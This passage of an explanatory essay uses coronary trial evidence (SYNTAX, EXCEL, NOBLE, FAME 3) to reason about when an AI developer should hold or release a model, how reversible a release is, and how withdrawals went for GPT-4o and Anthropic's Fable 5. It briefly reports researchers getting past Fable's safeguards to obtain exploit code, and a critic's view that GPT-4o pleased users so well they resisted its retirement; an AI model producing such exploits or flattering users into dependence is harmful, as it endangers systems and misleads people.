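SYNTAX data show the same effect. *Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction following Elective Percutaneous Coronary Interventions* compares the universal definition with a US cardiology society's definition, which relies mainly on blood tests, as EXCEL's does.

| Result, angioplasty against bypass | Definition based mainly on blood tests | Universal definition |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTAX: heart attack around the procedure | 5.7% v 16.5% | 3.0% v 2.1% |
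| SYNTAX: death, stroke, heart attack or repeat procedure at five years | 38.4% v 36.6% | 37.5% v 25.8% |
| EXCEL: death, stroke or heart attack | No significant difference | 141 v 102 events |

The patients and treatments were the same in both columns. The treatments looked about equal under the blood-test definition, but bypass was clearly better under the universal definition.

One way to choose between the definitions is to compare how well they predict death, but the trials conflict and neither definition is clearly right. In EXCEL, patients who had a heart attack under the trial's own definition were more likely to die within five years, whichever procedure they had. *Revascularization strategies in Non-ST segment elevation myocardial infarction* reports that under the universal definition this was true only after bypass, which supports the EXCEL investigators' choice. In SYNTAX, however,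 a heart attack under the universal definition was associated with three times the hazard of death over ten years, compared with 1.32 times under the EXCEL type of definition, where the confidence interval included no effect.

NOBLE made the opposite choices, leaving out heart attacks around the procedure and counting repeat procedures, and both favoured bypass. This probably explains much of why the two trials reached different conclusions, even though they studied similar patients at about the same time.

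The dispute affected the advice doctors received. The 2018 European guidelines recommended angioplasty and bypass equally for left main patients with less complex disease. After the BBC's report, the European surgeons' association withdrew its support for that advice. In October 2020 the European Society of Cardiology agreed to review it in light of the longer-term results.

### FAME 3 and the ten-year results for left main disease

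FAME 3 tested a newer form of angioplasty in three-vessel disease, where SYNTAX had found the largest benefit from bypass. The investigators enrolled 1,500 patients between 2014 and 2019. Cardiologists measured the blood pressure on each side of a narrowing and placed a stent only if the pressure beyond it was 80% or less of the pressure before it. Angioplasty failed to show non-inferiority to bypass on the main outcome at one year, which included repeat procedures.

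At five years, 53 of the 757 angioplasty patients and 51 of the 743 bypass patients had died, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Another Chapter in the PCI Vs. CABG Saga* (2025). The number of strokes was also similar (14 after angioplasty and 21 after bypass). But 60 angioplasty patients had a heart attack, compared with 38 bypass patients, and 112 needed a repeat procedure, compared with 55.

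The equal numbers of deaths at five years in FAME 3 do not rule out the survival advantage that SYNTAX found for bypass. A rough calculation from the FAME 3 counts puts the risk of death after angioplasty at 1.02 times the risk after bypass, with a 95% range from about 0.7 to 1.5, which includes SYNTAX's hazard ratio of 1.42 for three-vessel disease. FAME 3 also needs five more years of follow-up before it can be compared with SYNTAX at ten years.

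The ten-year evidence for left main disease is now much stronger. *Percutaneous coronary intervention versus coronary artery bypass grafting for unprotected left main stenosis* (Holck, Holm and colleagues, April 2026) reports the final results of the NOBLE trial, based on 1,184 patients. After ten years, 23% of the angioplasty group and 25% of the bypass group had died, a hazard ratio of 0.93 (0.74 to 1.18). If bypass had a delayed survival benefit, it should have appeared in the second half of the trial, but between years five and ten, 15% died after angioplasty and 17% after bypass (Sava, *NOBLE trial*, 2026).

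A month later, researchers in Boston presented a pooled analysis of 4,394 patients from the four major left main trials: SYNTAX, PRECOMBAT, NOBLE and EXCEL. Cardiovascular News' *Meta-analysis shows comparable rates of mortality at 10-years* (2026) reports ten-year death rates of 23.5% after angioplasty and 23.1% after bypass. The rates were 11.2% and 10.2% in the first five years, and 13.8% and 14.9% in the next five.

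EXCEL supplied 43% of the patients, so its 3.1-point gap in deaths is enough to produce a gap of about 1.3 points in the total. EXCEL therefore accounts for the whole one-point gap at five years, and the other three trials together show none. That makes chance a more believable explanation for EXCEL's extra deaths. But EXCEL contributed only five years of data, so the results after five years include no patients from the one left main trial in which deaths clearly diverged.

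### Why the gap in deaths may have narrowed

Better stents can't explain the left main results, because left main patients in SYNTAX had similar death rates after either procedure even with the early stents. The left main artery is wide and carries a lot of blood, which helps a stent stay open. Patient selection matters too. Doctors enrolled only people suited to both procedures, and *Recent Evidence on Advances in PCI Treatment for Left Main Coronary Artery Disease* puts the share with highly complex disease at just 22%. In screening for SYNTAX, doctors judged 1,077 of 4,337 patients suitable only for bypass. The trials provide no evidence that angioplasty would have worked as well for such patients.

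William Fearon, who led FAME 3, credits newer stents and pressure measurements with reducing the gap between angioplasty and bypass in three-vessel disease. Measuring pressure lets the cardiologist leave harmless narrowings alone, which could help because every stent adds some risk. In SYNTAX, patients with more than 100 millimetres of stent had about twice the hazard of death of those with less, although patients with more disease also tend to receive more stents.

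Drugs have probably helped too. Statins act on plaque throughout the arteries, including the parts a stent doesn't cover, so they may provide some of the protection that once required a graft. SYNTAX patients who were taking the full set of recommended drugs at five years had about half the hazard of death over the next five years. People who keep taking their medicine may be healthier in other ways, so the drugs may not account for the whole difference.

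The death rate after bypass also fell, from 11.4% at five years in SYNTAX to 7% in FAME 3. Better stents cannot explain that drop, so either medical care had improved for everyone or FAME 3 enrolled lower-risk patients. In either case, bypass had fewer deaths to prevent.

Bypass may have room to improve. Guidelines now recommend more than one arterial graft, but only a quarter of the FAME 3 bypass patients received more than one. In SYNTAX, patients with several arterial grafts had a 34% lower hazard of death than angioplasty patients. With a single arterial graft, the hazard was 17% lower, a difference that could have been due to chance. Using a machine to circulate the blood during surgery may also matter. *Impact of on-pump and off-pump coronary artery bypass grafting* (Kageyama, Serruys and colleagues, 2023) found a 21% lower hazard of death than after angioplasty when surgeons used the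 machine, but almost no difference when they operated without it. Only 128 patients had surgery without the machine, and surgeons chose the method themselves, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What has not narrowed

The three trials below each have five-year results. They enrolled different patients and used different definitions, so the table gives only a rough picture of change over time.

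| Five-year result, angioplasty against bypass | SYNTAX | NOBLE | FAME 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 2005–2007 | 2008–2015 | 2014–2019 |
| Disease | Three-vessel or left main | Left main | Three-vessel |
| Deaths | 13.9% v 11.4% | 9% v 9% | 7% v 7% |
| Heart attacks | 9.7% v 3.8% | 8% v 3%, excluding those around the procedure | 8% v 5% |
| Repeat procedures | 25.9% v 13.7% | 17% v 10% | 112 v 55 patients |

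Repeat procedures have become less common after both treatments, but they are still about twice as common after angioplasty as after bypass. Heart attacks are also still more common after angioplasty, though the difference was smaller in FAME 3 than in the earlier trials.

Bypass still carries higher early risks. In NOBLE, 26% of bypass patients and 2% of angioplasty patients needed a blood transfusion, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Nordic–Baltic–British Left Main Revascularisation Study*. Within 30 days, 1.2% had died after bypass and 0.34% after angioplasty, though so few patients died that the difference could be due to chance. Fearon suggests that some patients would accept a higher risk of a later heart attack to avoid the recovery from surgery.

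Surgeons therefore object when cardiologists treat equal death rates as equal results. Holck and colleagues concluded that angioplasty is "equally as safe as CABG" for patients who can have either. But CTSNet, a website for heart and chest surgeons, points out that their ten-year analysis does not cover heart attacks, strokes, repeat procedures or causes of death. This objection is sound, because the ten-year data support a claim only about survival, and bypass patients had fewer heart attacks in the five-year data.

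In a comment on the same site, Hiroyuki Tsukui goes further and argues that the trial was unfair to bypass. More of the bypass patients had severe symptoms at the start (24%, versus 18% of angioplasty patients), and they had more narrowings to treat. Patients who arrived with an acute heart problem also waited a median of six days for bypass and one day for angioplasty. Tsukui believes these delays masked better bypass results in stable patients.

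The figures do not support that last claim. Among stable patients, the hazard ratio for death was 1.04 (0.80 to 1.34), so bypass had no clear advantage that could have been hidden. The delay may still have harmed the acute patients, who had a lower death rate with angioplasty. But if patients usually wait longer for surgery, the harm from waiting is part of the effect of choosing surgery. A developer should count the harm from a hold in the same way, based on how long holds usually last rather than how long it planned to wait.

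### When old evidence about releases expires

The last SYNTAX patient joined in 2007, and the ten-year results came out in 2019. Any trial that measures ten-year outcomes has a delay like this, and the quick option changes in the meantime. A developer faces the same problem over months. Suppose its records show that the models it held for longer testing caused fewer serious incidents than the ones it released early. If it has since added a better classifier, or can now suspend an abusive user within minutes, the records probably exaggerate the danger of an early release today, but the developer can't tell from them by how much.

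Ignoring the old records would also be a mistake. Stents improved, but a stent still treats only one part of an artery, and angioplasty patients in later trials still had more heart attacks and repeat procedures than bypass patients. The developer should ask which past harms depended on something it has since replaced. A new filter may block requests that the old one let through, but it doesn't affect tools that users have already built with the model. The slower option may also have improved, for instance if testers have found faster ways to uncover dangerous abilities.

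The dispute over EXCEL suggests that the developer should check how it counts incidents. Its logs will record misuse of a model it has released, but nobody keeps a similar log of software flaws that stayed open because defenders lacked a model it held back. Comparing logged incidents will therefore make holding look safer than it is, much as a definition that relies on chest pain could miss heart attacks after surgery. The developer should define serious harm before looking at the results, then search for it equally hard under both options. It should also repeat the comparison with a second reasonable definition, because the records don't settle the question if the better option depends on the definition used.

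Finally, the developer should check whether the records cover the kind of system it is about to release. An average over all past releases could hide that holding helped with some systems and not others, as the overall SYNTAX result did for the two kinds of artery disease. But SYNTAX had 1,800 patients to divide into groups. A developer with perhaps twenty past releases will have to rely more on an explanation of why holding should help in this case, such as a specific danger that further tests could reveal and the developer could then fix.

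## Finding the break-even time and choosing the time horizon

Even if the slower option lasts longer, its losses come first, and a patient or a developer may not have enough time to make up for them. A life-expectancy rule is meant to set how much time is enough. The calculation behind it is short, but it is easy to stop halfway, at the point where equal numbers of patients are alive after either treatment. By then the slower option has only caught up in the number of survivors, and it needs about as long again to make up for the time its patients lost at the start.

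### Why one hazard ratio is not enough

When surgery harms patients early but protects them later, the survival curves cross and a single hazard ratio can mislead. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, point out that the ratio then depends on how long the investigators followed the patients. *Practical methods for incorporating summary time-to-event data into meta-analysis* accepts a single ratio as a rough average if the effect changes in size but not direction over time.

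*Life expectancy difference and life expectancy ratio* (Dehbi, Royston and Hackshaw, 2017) gives an example from a trial of a drug for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung. The survival curves crossed at about ten months, although the overall hazard ratio of 0.68 suggests a steady benefit. Before the crossing, patients on the drug lost an average of half a month of life compared with the control group, and afterwards they gained 3.8 months. The trial had only 68 patients, and the later gain was not statistically significant.

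Investigators can separate the two phases with a landmark analysis, which compares outcomes after a chosen time among patients who have not yet had the event. In EXCEL, the left-main trial, 15.4% of the angioplasty group and 14.7% of the bypass group had died or had a stroke or heart attack by three years. Counting only from day 30, the figures were 11.5% and 7.9%, according to *2018 ESC/EACTS Guidelines on myocardial revascularization* (Sousa-Uva, Neumann and colleagues, 2018). The later figures show a clear advantage for bypass but, like the BASIL comparison of two-year survivors, they leave out the early events.

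The restricted mean survival time covers both phases. It is the average time patients live within a chosen horizon T, and it equals the area under the survival function S(t), the curve of patients still alive, up to that point:

μ(T) = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt.

Subtracting one treatment's restricted mean from the other's gives the average time gained or lost. The average survival times from BASIL were restricted means. The difference still depends on the horizon T, so Royston and Parmar want investigators to state the horizon they used, and suggest trying several.

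### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of patients die at once after the quick option and the rest then face a hazard of 5% a year. After the durable option, 4% die at once and the hazard is then 4% a year. The survival functions are

quick: S(t) = 0.99 e^(−0.05t)

durable: S(t) = 0.96 e^(−0.04t)

They are equal when t = ln(0.99/0.96) / 0.01, which is about 3.1 years. To find the break-even time, set the areas under the two curves equal:

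0.99 (1 − e^(−0.05T)) / 0.05 = 0.96 (1 − e^(−0.04T)) / 0.04.

This has no neat solution, but trying values of T gives about 6.5 years.

| Years since treatment | Alive after quick option | Alive after durable option | Average time gained so far with durable option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2% | 92.2% | −9 days |
| 3.1 | 84.9% | 84.9% | −16 days |
| 5 | 77.1% | 78.6% | −11 days |
| 6.5 | 71.5% | 74.0% | 0 |
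| 10 | 60.0% | 64.4% | +44 days |

Survival with the durable option starts three percentage points lower than with the quick option and gains about one point a year on it, so the two are equal after roughly three years. By then, patients given the durable option have lived less time on average, and making up the difference takes about three more years. At five years, more patients in a trial would be alive after the durable option, but the quick option is still slightly better for a patient with a five-year horizon.

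A single ratio would not show all this, because the ratio changes with the time horizon. The cumulative hazard after the durable option is 1.35 times that after the quick one at one year, 1.00 times at the crossing and 0.86 times at ten years.

The invented figures for surgery are fairly close to real ones. The Hospitalist reported that in records of 348,341 US bypass patients, 3% had died by 30 days, 8% by one year and 11% by two years. The hazard fell more gradually than in the example, but by the second year it was between 3% and 4%.

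### Discounting and small errors

Economists often discount future benefits, counting a later year of life as worth somewhat less than a year now. A cost analysis of FREEDOM, the trial in patients with diabetes, discounted by 3% a year, according to Cardiovascular Business. Discounting delays the break-even time because the durable option's gains come later than its losses. It doesn't change when the curves cross, because it shrinks both by the same factor at each moment.

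| Change to the example | Curves cross | Total life-years equal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 years | 6.5 years |
| Discount at 3% a year | 3.1 years | 6.7 years |
| Discount at 10% a year | 3.1 years | 7.5 years |
| Durable option's late hazard is 3.5% | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Durable option's late hazard is 4.5% | 6.2 years | 13.8 years |
| Durable option's late hazard is 5% | Never | Never |

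An ordinary discount rate has little effect on the break-even time, but an error of half a percentage point a year in the late hazard is enough to double it. Improving the quick option has a similar effect. If better stents cut its late hazard from 5% to 4.5%, the break-even time would be 13.6 years.

Trials can rarely measure the late hazard that precisely. Among 1,000 patients followed for five years after the durable option, a late hazard of 4% would cause about 174 deaths and one of 4.5% about 193. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 19 deaths between two groups of that size. The groups in SYNTAX were slightly smaller, so even a large trial could leave the break-even time uncertain by many years. Anyone who quotes a single cutoff should also give the range.

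### An average life expectancy is not a date

Life expectancy is an average, and some patients live far beyond it, so it would be wrong to choose between the options based on whether a patient's life expectancy exceeds the break-even time of 6.5 years.

Suppose the patients in the example also have another illness that adds a steady hazard of 28% a year after either treatment. The quick option then gives an average of 0.99/0.33 years of life and the durable option 0.96/0.32. Both equal three years, so the two options are equally good for these patients, even though the break-even time is 6.5 years. Most of them die before 6.5 years and lose a little by choosing the durable option, but about 12% live longer, and their gains offset the others' losses. A doctor who used 6.5 years as the cutoff for average life expectancy would choose the quick option too often.

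That calculation assumes the other illness leaves the risk of surgery unchanged, but illness and frailty often make an operation more dangerous. If 8% of patients rather than 4% died at once after the durable option, the break-even time in the original example would rise to nearly 17 years. Doctors therefore need to estimate a patient's early risk as well as their life expectancy.

### What the heart data add

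Formica, Hernandez-Vaquero and colleagues calculated restricted mean survival times in *Surgical and percutaneous coronary revascularization*, using four heart trials with 5,180 patients, including SYNTAX and FREEDOM. They reconstructed the patient data from the published survival curves. Compared with angioplasty, bypass added an average of 25 days of life over five years, 1.7 months over eight years and 2.4 months over ten.

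Death rates were similar in the first year, so bypass had no large early survival deficit to make up. For patients fit enough to enter these trials, survival alone therefore gives little basis for setting a cutoff.

The death rate was no longer lower after bypass than after angioplasty from about year six, but the average gain in years lived kept growing up to year ten because more bypass patients were still alive. That gain would shrink only if the number still alive later became lower for bypass than for angioplasty. These results suggest that the case for bypass is stronger for younger patients, who have longer to live, although Formica and colleagues infer that it may be weaker.

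The benefit of bypass also varies widely between patients. 2 Minute Medicine's *Coronary bypass survival benefits shine in high-risk patients* (2013) describes an analysis of 105,156 US Medicare patients aged 66 or older with disease in several coronary arteries. Five years after treatment, 74.1% of the bypass patients and 71.9% of the angioplasty patients were alive. Bypass added an average of 0.053 years of life (about 19 days) over those five years, but its predicted effect for different groups of patients ranged from a loss of 0.017 years (six days) to a gain of 0.579 years (about seven months). Patients with diabetes, heart failure, leg-artery disease or a history of smoking gained most.

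About 41% of the patients had better predicted survival with angioplasty. Choosing bypass for them would shorten their lives by at most about a week on average, while choosing angioplasty for a patient at the other extreme could shorten life by months. If survival were all that mattered, a doctor unsure which group a patient belonged to would lean towards bypass. But patients also care about the operation and the recovery, and an extra week or two of expected life may not be worth going through either. Doctors and patients chose the treatments in this study, and the researchers could match patients only on recorded characteristics.

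Age alone is a poor guide to which patients should avoid surgery. Among the 575 SYNTAX patients over 70, those who had bypass lived an average of 0.2 years longer within ten years than those who had angioplasty, with a confidence interval from 0.4 years shorter to 0.7 years longer (Ono, Serruys and colleagues, *10-Year Follow-Up After Revascularization in Elderly Patients With Complex Coronary Artery Disease*, 2021). The survival advantage looked larger in younger patients, but the difference between the age groups could easily have been due to chance. 2 Minute Medicine's *Patient age & benefit of PCI vs CABG* (2012) reports the opposite pattern: in ten pooled trials with 7,812 patients, bypass did relatively better in older people.

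Outcomes other than survival can also be added up over time. In *Comparison of coronary revascularization strategies in older adults*, Shah, Alabaster and colleagues (2022) counted days alive and out of hospital, a measure that counts recovery time on a ward against surgery. Among 3,871 patients aged 65 or older with an acute heart problem, bypass patients had about six more of these days than angioplasty patients after one year, 56 more after three and 131 more after five. The six-day difference could be due to chance. Some of the later gap may be too, or may reflect doctors' reluctance to operate on the frailest patients, which statistical adjustment can only partly correct for.

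### How heart guidelines treat frailty and life expectancy

Heart specialists consider life expectancy when choosing between bypass and angioplasty. In Cardiovascular Business' *How to choose between CABG and PCI when treating coronary artery disease*, the surgeon Puskas describes bypass as best for younger, healthier patients with complex disease. Frail patients, and older ones with less time to live, usually get angioplasty. This is a general tendency, with no set threshold like the two years once used for leg arteries.

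The 2018 European guidelines gave three main criteria for choosing between angioplasty and bypass: the predicted risk of death from surgery, the complexity of the disease, and how fully each procedure could restore blood flow. Sousa-Uva and colleagues found no established cutoff for low surgical risk. They also warned that the standard risk scores omit frailty, so doctors should discuss a patient's case as a team rather than rely on a score.

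More recent American advice gives more weight to frailty. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2025), a summary of its November 2025 statement on restoring blood flow in older adults, lists four kinds of risk to assess: the patient's general clinical risk, the state of the circulation, the difficulty of the arteries and procedure, and "geriatric risk", which includes frailty and cognitive impairment. Its key points call for an individual approach and set no minimum life expectancy for bypass.

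HCN's *AHA Issues Scientific Statement on Coronary Artery Revascularization in Older Adults* reports that frailty predicts complications after an invasive procedure. It also advises doctors to ask whether a patient cares more about relief from symptoms or a longer life. The answer can change the time horizon, because a ten-year survival figure is little help to someone who mainly wants less chest pain over the next year.

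The American College of Cardiology's *Cardiovascular Care for Older Adults Should Account for Cognitive Impairment and Frailty* (2026) estimates that two-thirds of older adults who have angioplasty are frail. The heart trials mostly enrolled people fit for either angioplasty or bypass, so doctors have the least direct evidence for frail patients, whose time horizon is the hardest to judge.

### What corresponds to life expectancy in an AI release

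Treatment stops mattering to a patient at death, but an AI system has no single endpoint, so a developer has to ask separately how long it will serve the model, how long copies will exist, and how long the effects will last.

An AI system's service life can be very short. In June 2026 Anthropic took its Fable 5 model offline days after launching it. On November 9 it released a newer version, Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). An old version can stay in service after a new one is released, but many users may switch within months.

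Copies of a model can last much longer. A developer may keep the weights after it stops serving the model, and if it has published them, anyone else can keep them too.

The effects of releasing a model can continue after it goes offline. If someone uses the model to find a software flaw and discloses the flaw, attackers can exploit it on any affected system that hasn't been fixed. Workers who have stopped practising a skill do not recover it immediately. A company that has reorganised its work around the model has to find a replacement or rebuild what it had before.

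Developers may treat a model's service life like a patient's life expectancy and conclude that a model due for replacement within a year should be released at once. Some invented figures show when that reasoning works. Suppose a model provides 10 units of benefit for each month it is in service, and a three-month hold would use up three of those months. Releasing it now would cause an extra 2 units of harm a month, because attackers would learn ways around its safeguards and build tools with it. The hold would prevent all of this extra harm.

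| Service ends | Extra harm ends | Net benefit, release now | Net benefit, hold | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | Month 12 | 96 | 90 | Release, by 6 |
| Month 6 | Month 6 | 48 | 30 | Release, by 18 |
| Month 12 | Month 24 | 72 | 90 | Hold, by 18 |
| Month 6 | Month 24 | 12 | 30 | Hold, by 18 |

Holding the system gives up 30 units of benefit, and releasing it now adds 2 units of harm a month, so holding is better only if the extra harm lasts more than 15 months. Shortening the service from 12 months to 6 strengthens the case for releasing now if the harm ends with the service, but holding is better for either service length if the harm continues to month 24. The developer therefore can't decide from the replacement date alone and needs to estimate how long the extra harm will last.

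The developer must apply the same reasoning to benefits. If defenders use the model to fix a flaw in the first month after release, the flaw stays fixed after the model is retired. Counting benefits only until the end of service while counting harms for years afterwards would unfairly favour holding the model.

It should also count only the harm that the hold would prevent. If people would lose the same skills whether the model came out in March or June, a three-month hold would only postpone that loss, even if the loss lasted for decades. A long-lasting harm favours holding if the extra time lets the developer make it smaller or less likely.

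Nobody will know the duration exactly, and the most likely value may be the wrong one to use. In the same example, suppose the extra harm has an 80% chance of ending after six months and a 20% chance of lasting five years. Releasing now is better if the harm lasts six months, the most likely duration. But the average duration is 16.8 months, just past the 15-month break-even point, so holding is slightly better on average. Lowering the chance of the five-year outcome from 20% to 15% would reverse that result, so a developer with figures this close should try other plausible durations and probabilities before relying on the answer.

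## Testing whether a quick release can be undone

The case for a quick release depends on the developer being able to correct it. Angioplasty is justified in a similar way, since doctors can repeat the procedure or move on to bypass if the artery narrows again. But a second procedure has its own risks, and a developer may be able to switch a model off within hours but not undo the effects it has already had.

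### What a second procedure costs the patient

*Impact of repeat revascularization within 5 years on 10-year mortality* (Wang, Lunardi and colleagues, 2023) examined whether repeat procedures were linked to later deaths among the 1,800 SYNTAX patients. Within five years, 330 of them had at least one repeat procedure, and 93 of those had two or more.

| First treatment | Dead at ten years, repeat within five years | Dead at ten years, no repeat | Adjusted hazard ratio |
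|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 28.2% | 26.1% | 1.17 (0.93 to 1.48) |
| Angioplasty | 33.5% | 26.8% | 1.29 (0.97 to 1.72) |
| Bypass | 17.6% | 25.5% | 0.74 (0.46 to 1.20) |

Chance could explain any of these differences. But among the 330 patients who had a repeat procedure, the hazard of death was about twice as high for those whose first treatment was angioplasty (hazard ratio 2.09, range 1.21 to 3.61).

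This doesn't show that repeating an angioplasty causes deaths. The angioplasty patients who needed a repeat were more likely to have diabetes, and their doctors had more often left some diseased arteries untreated. Among bypass patients, the bias probably ran the other way. Those who had a repeat procedure had started with a lower predicted surgical risk and fewer previous heart attacks, which explains their low death rate better than a protective effect of the second procedure does. Wang and colleagues adjusted for many such differences but could not adjust for all of them.

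Timing also distorts the comparison. Patients who die in the first year have little chance of a repeat, so those in the repeat group are there partly because they lived long enough to need one. Comparing only the 330 has the same weakness as comparing BASIL's two-year survivors, because the first treatment affects who is in the group.

Other studies suggest that repeat procedures carry a risk. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of EXCEL in which patients who had a repeat procedure were more likely to die within three years, whichever treatment came first. They also cite a pooled analysis of 21 angioplasty trials that linked repeat treatment of the same narrowing to higher mortality, mainly because more of these patients later had heart attacks.

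The kind of repeat procedure also seems to matter. Patients who had angioplasty first and bypass later had no clear excess of deaths (hazard ratio 1.24, from 0.72 to 2.11). Patients who had a second bypass had a hazard almost seven times that of bypass patients who needed no repeat. That figure is unreliable because very few patients had a second bypass and they usually had severe disease, but guidelines also favor angioplasty for patients whose bypass has failed. On this evidence, starting with angioplasty leaves bypass available, while bypass is hard to redo. Unlike a surgeon who has performed a bypass, a developer that holds a release can reverse its choice at any time, though it can't recover the benefits lost in the meantime.

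Like BASIL, the main SYNTAX comparison counted every patient's results under their first treatment, so it already includes the burden of repeat procedures. Developers have no such trial for their releases, so they have to estimate how often they will need to correct a release and how burdensome the correction will be.

### Six questions for grading a release

The developer should answer these questions separately for each harm on its list, because a release can be reversible for some harms but not others.

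1. **Can it withdraw access?** It can for a model on its own servers. It should also check whether it can cut off one group of users without cutting off everyone.
2. **Can it recall copies?** Hosting a model reduces the number of copies but doesn't rule out imitation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes distillation, in which people send a model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train another one. Nobody can switch off the imitation by switching off the original.
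3. **Can anyone undo the effects?** A company can repair a faulty program that a model wrote. It can't make thieves forget stolen data.
4. **How fast could all this happen?** The clock starts when the harm starts, which may be long before anyone notices it.
5. **Who can order it?** The developer should name a person, and a deputy for nights and weekends, and know which outside authorities could force a withdrawal.
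6. **Has it rehearsed?** A drill can reveal a forgotten cloud service that still offers the model, or a customer whose emergency system depends on it.

A release is *reversible* for a given harm if the developer can end access, recover the copies and repair the effects before the damage becomes serious. It is *partly reversible* if the developer can end access but copies or effects will remain. It is *irreversible* if the developer cannot end access, or if the harm would be complete before anyone could act. If nobody has clear authority to order a withdrawal, or nobody has practised one, the developer should rate the release one step less reversible.

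For the speed question, it helps to split the delay into parts. If a model causes r units of harm a day, and the developer takes N days to notice, D to decide and A to switch it off, then

total harm = r(N + D + A) + L,

where L is the harm that continues afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is 2, N is 20, D is 4, A is 1 and L is 60. The total is 110 units, of which 50 come before the shutdown. Cutting the shutdown from a day to an hour saves less than 2 units, whereas noticing the problem in half the time saves 20. A very fast off switch is therefore worth little to a developer that is slow to notice when it needs one.

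### GPT-4o: a withdrawal that users reversed

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any previous successor to the original model. OpenAI rolled back one update to GPT-4o in April 2025, then replaced the whole model with GPT-5 that August. According to Willison (2025), consumer accounts lost the older models without notice when they received GPT-5.

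Users protested, and within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restored GPT-4o for paying customers. He promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, often as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and some did both. Users had learned the model's quirks and built routines around them, and one creative professional called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) show a similar mixture. A Japanese user had cried all morning over a lost bond, while an English-speaking user complained that the new model contradicted itself. Lai's posts show why people objected, but they came from only 381 accounts, all taking part in a public campaign,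 so they don't show how many users felt the same way.

OpenAI then spent months preparing to remove GPT-4o a second time. OpenAI (2026) said that some customers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model, and that their complaints had influenced the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day.

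That 0.1% comes to 100,000 people for every 100 million users. It may understate users' attachment to GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. If the 0.1% is a share of all users, the total includes many who could not have chosen the model. The protest continued, and Wu collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026. But OpenAI did not bring the model back to ChatGPT this time.

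This attachment is especially hard to handle when a model is being withdrawn because people depend on it too much. Wu notes that OpenAI had listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's view that the campaign was evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. That is possible, but we can't tell from a protest alone whether it reflects harmful dependence or ordinary annoyance at losing a useful tool, and Lai found plenty of both.

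OpenAI could also limit the use it worried about without removing GPT-4o. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Some users objected to this switching too.

Even the final removal was partial. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the retired models remain available through the API, the interface developers use to build on a model. But on February 17, OpenAI shut down chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT. Wu found that the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. People attached to the later version therefore could not get it back, although businesses could keep using an older one.

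OpenAI could remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT at once, but it took six months to make the removal last. The company was replacing an older product, so it was free to reverse its decision. A developer that withdrew a popular model because it was dangerous would face the same pressure to bring it back and would have to resist.

Users can cope with a withdrawal more easily when they have notice. OpenAI gave API customers six months' notice, from June 2 to December 1, 2026, that it would withdraw some of its image models. An emergency leaves no time for notice, so the developer has to prepare users beforehand, for example by telling them at launch that it may withdraw the model and by keeping a tested replacement available.

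### The June 2026 order: withdrawal within hours

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred access by any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

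Both models were off worldwide by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, so the shutdown took less than seven hours. Anthropic cut off Americans too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The trigger was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's position as described by David Sacks, a former White House adviser, who said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

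Later tests supported Anthropic on the facts, though the company ran them itself. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If so, the shutdown prevented little harm of the kind the government feared, but it still tested how quickly a developer can withdraw a system on demand.

#### Who lost service

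Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers had an alternative. Those affected included partners in Project Glasswing, an invitation-only cybersecurity programme. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme.

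Those partners used the model to defend systems. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order and warning that it could weaken American cyber defences. Withdrawing a model that attackers and defenders can both use also takes it away from the defenders.

Customers can come to depend on a model within days, or at least claim to. Legion LegalTech, a US company, sued the government over the loss of Fable, which had been available for little more than three days, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company argued in its complaint that each further day without the model disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. A company suing over a loss has reason to emphasise it, but a small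 firm could plausibly rebuild a product around a better model in a few days.

#### How the models came back

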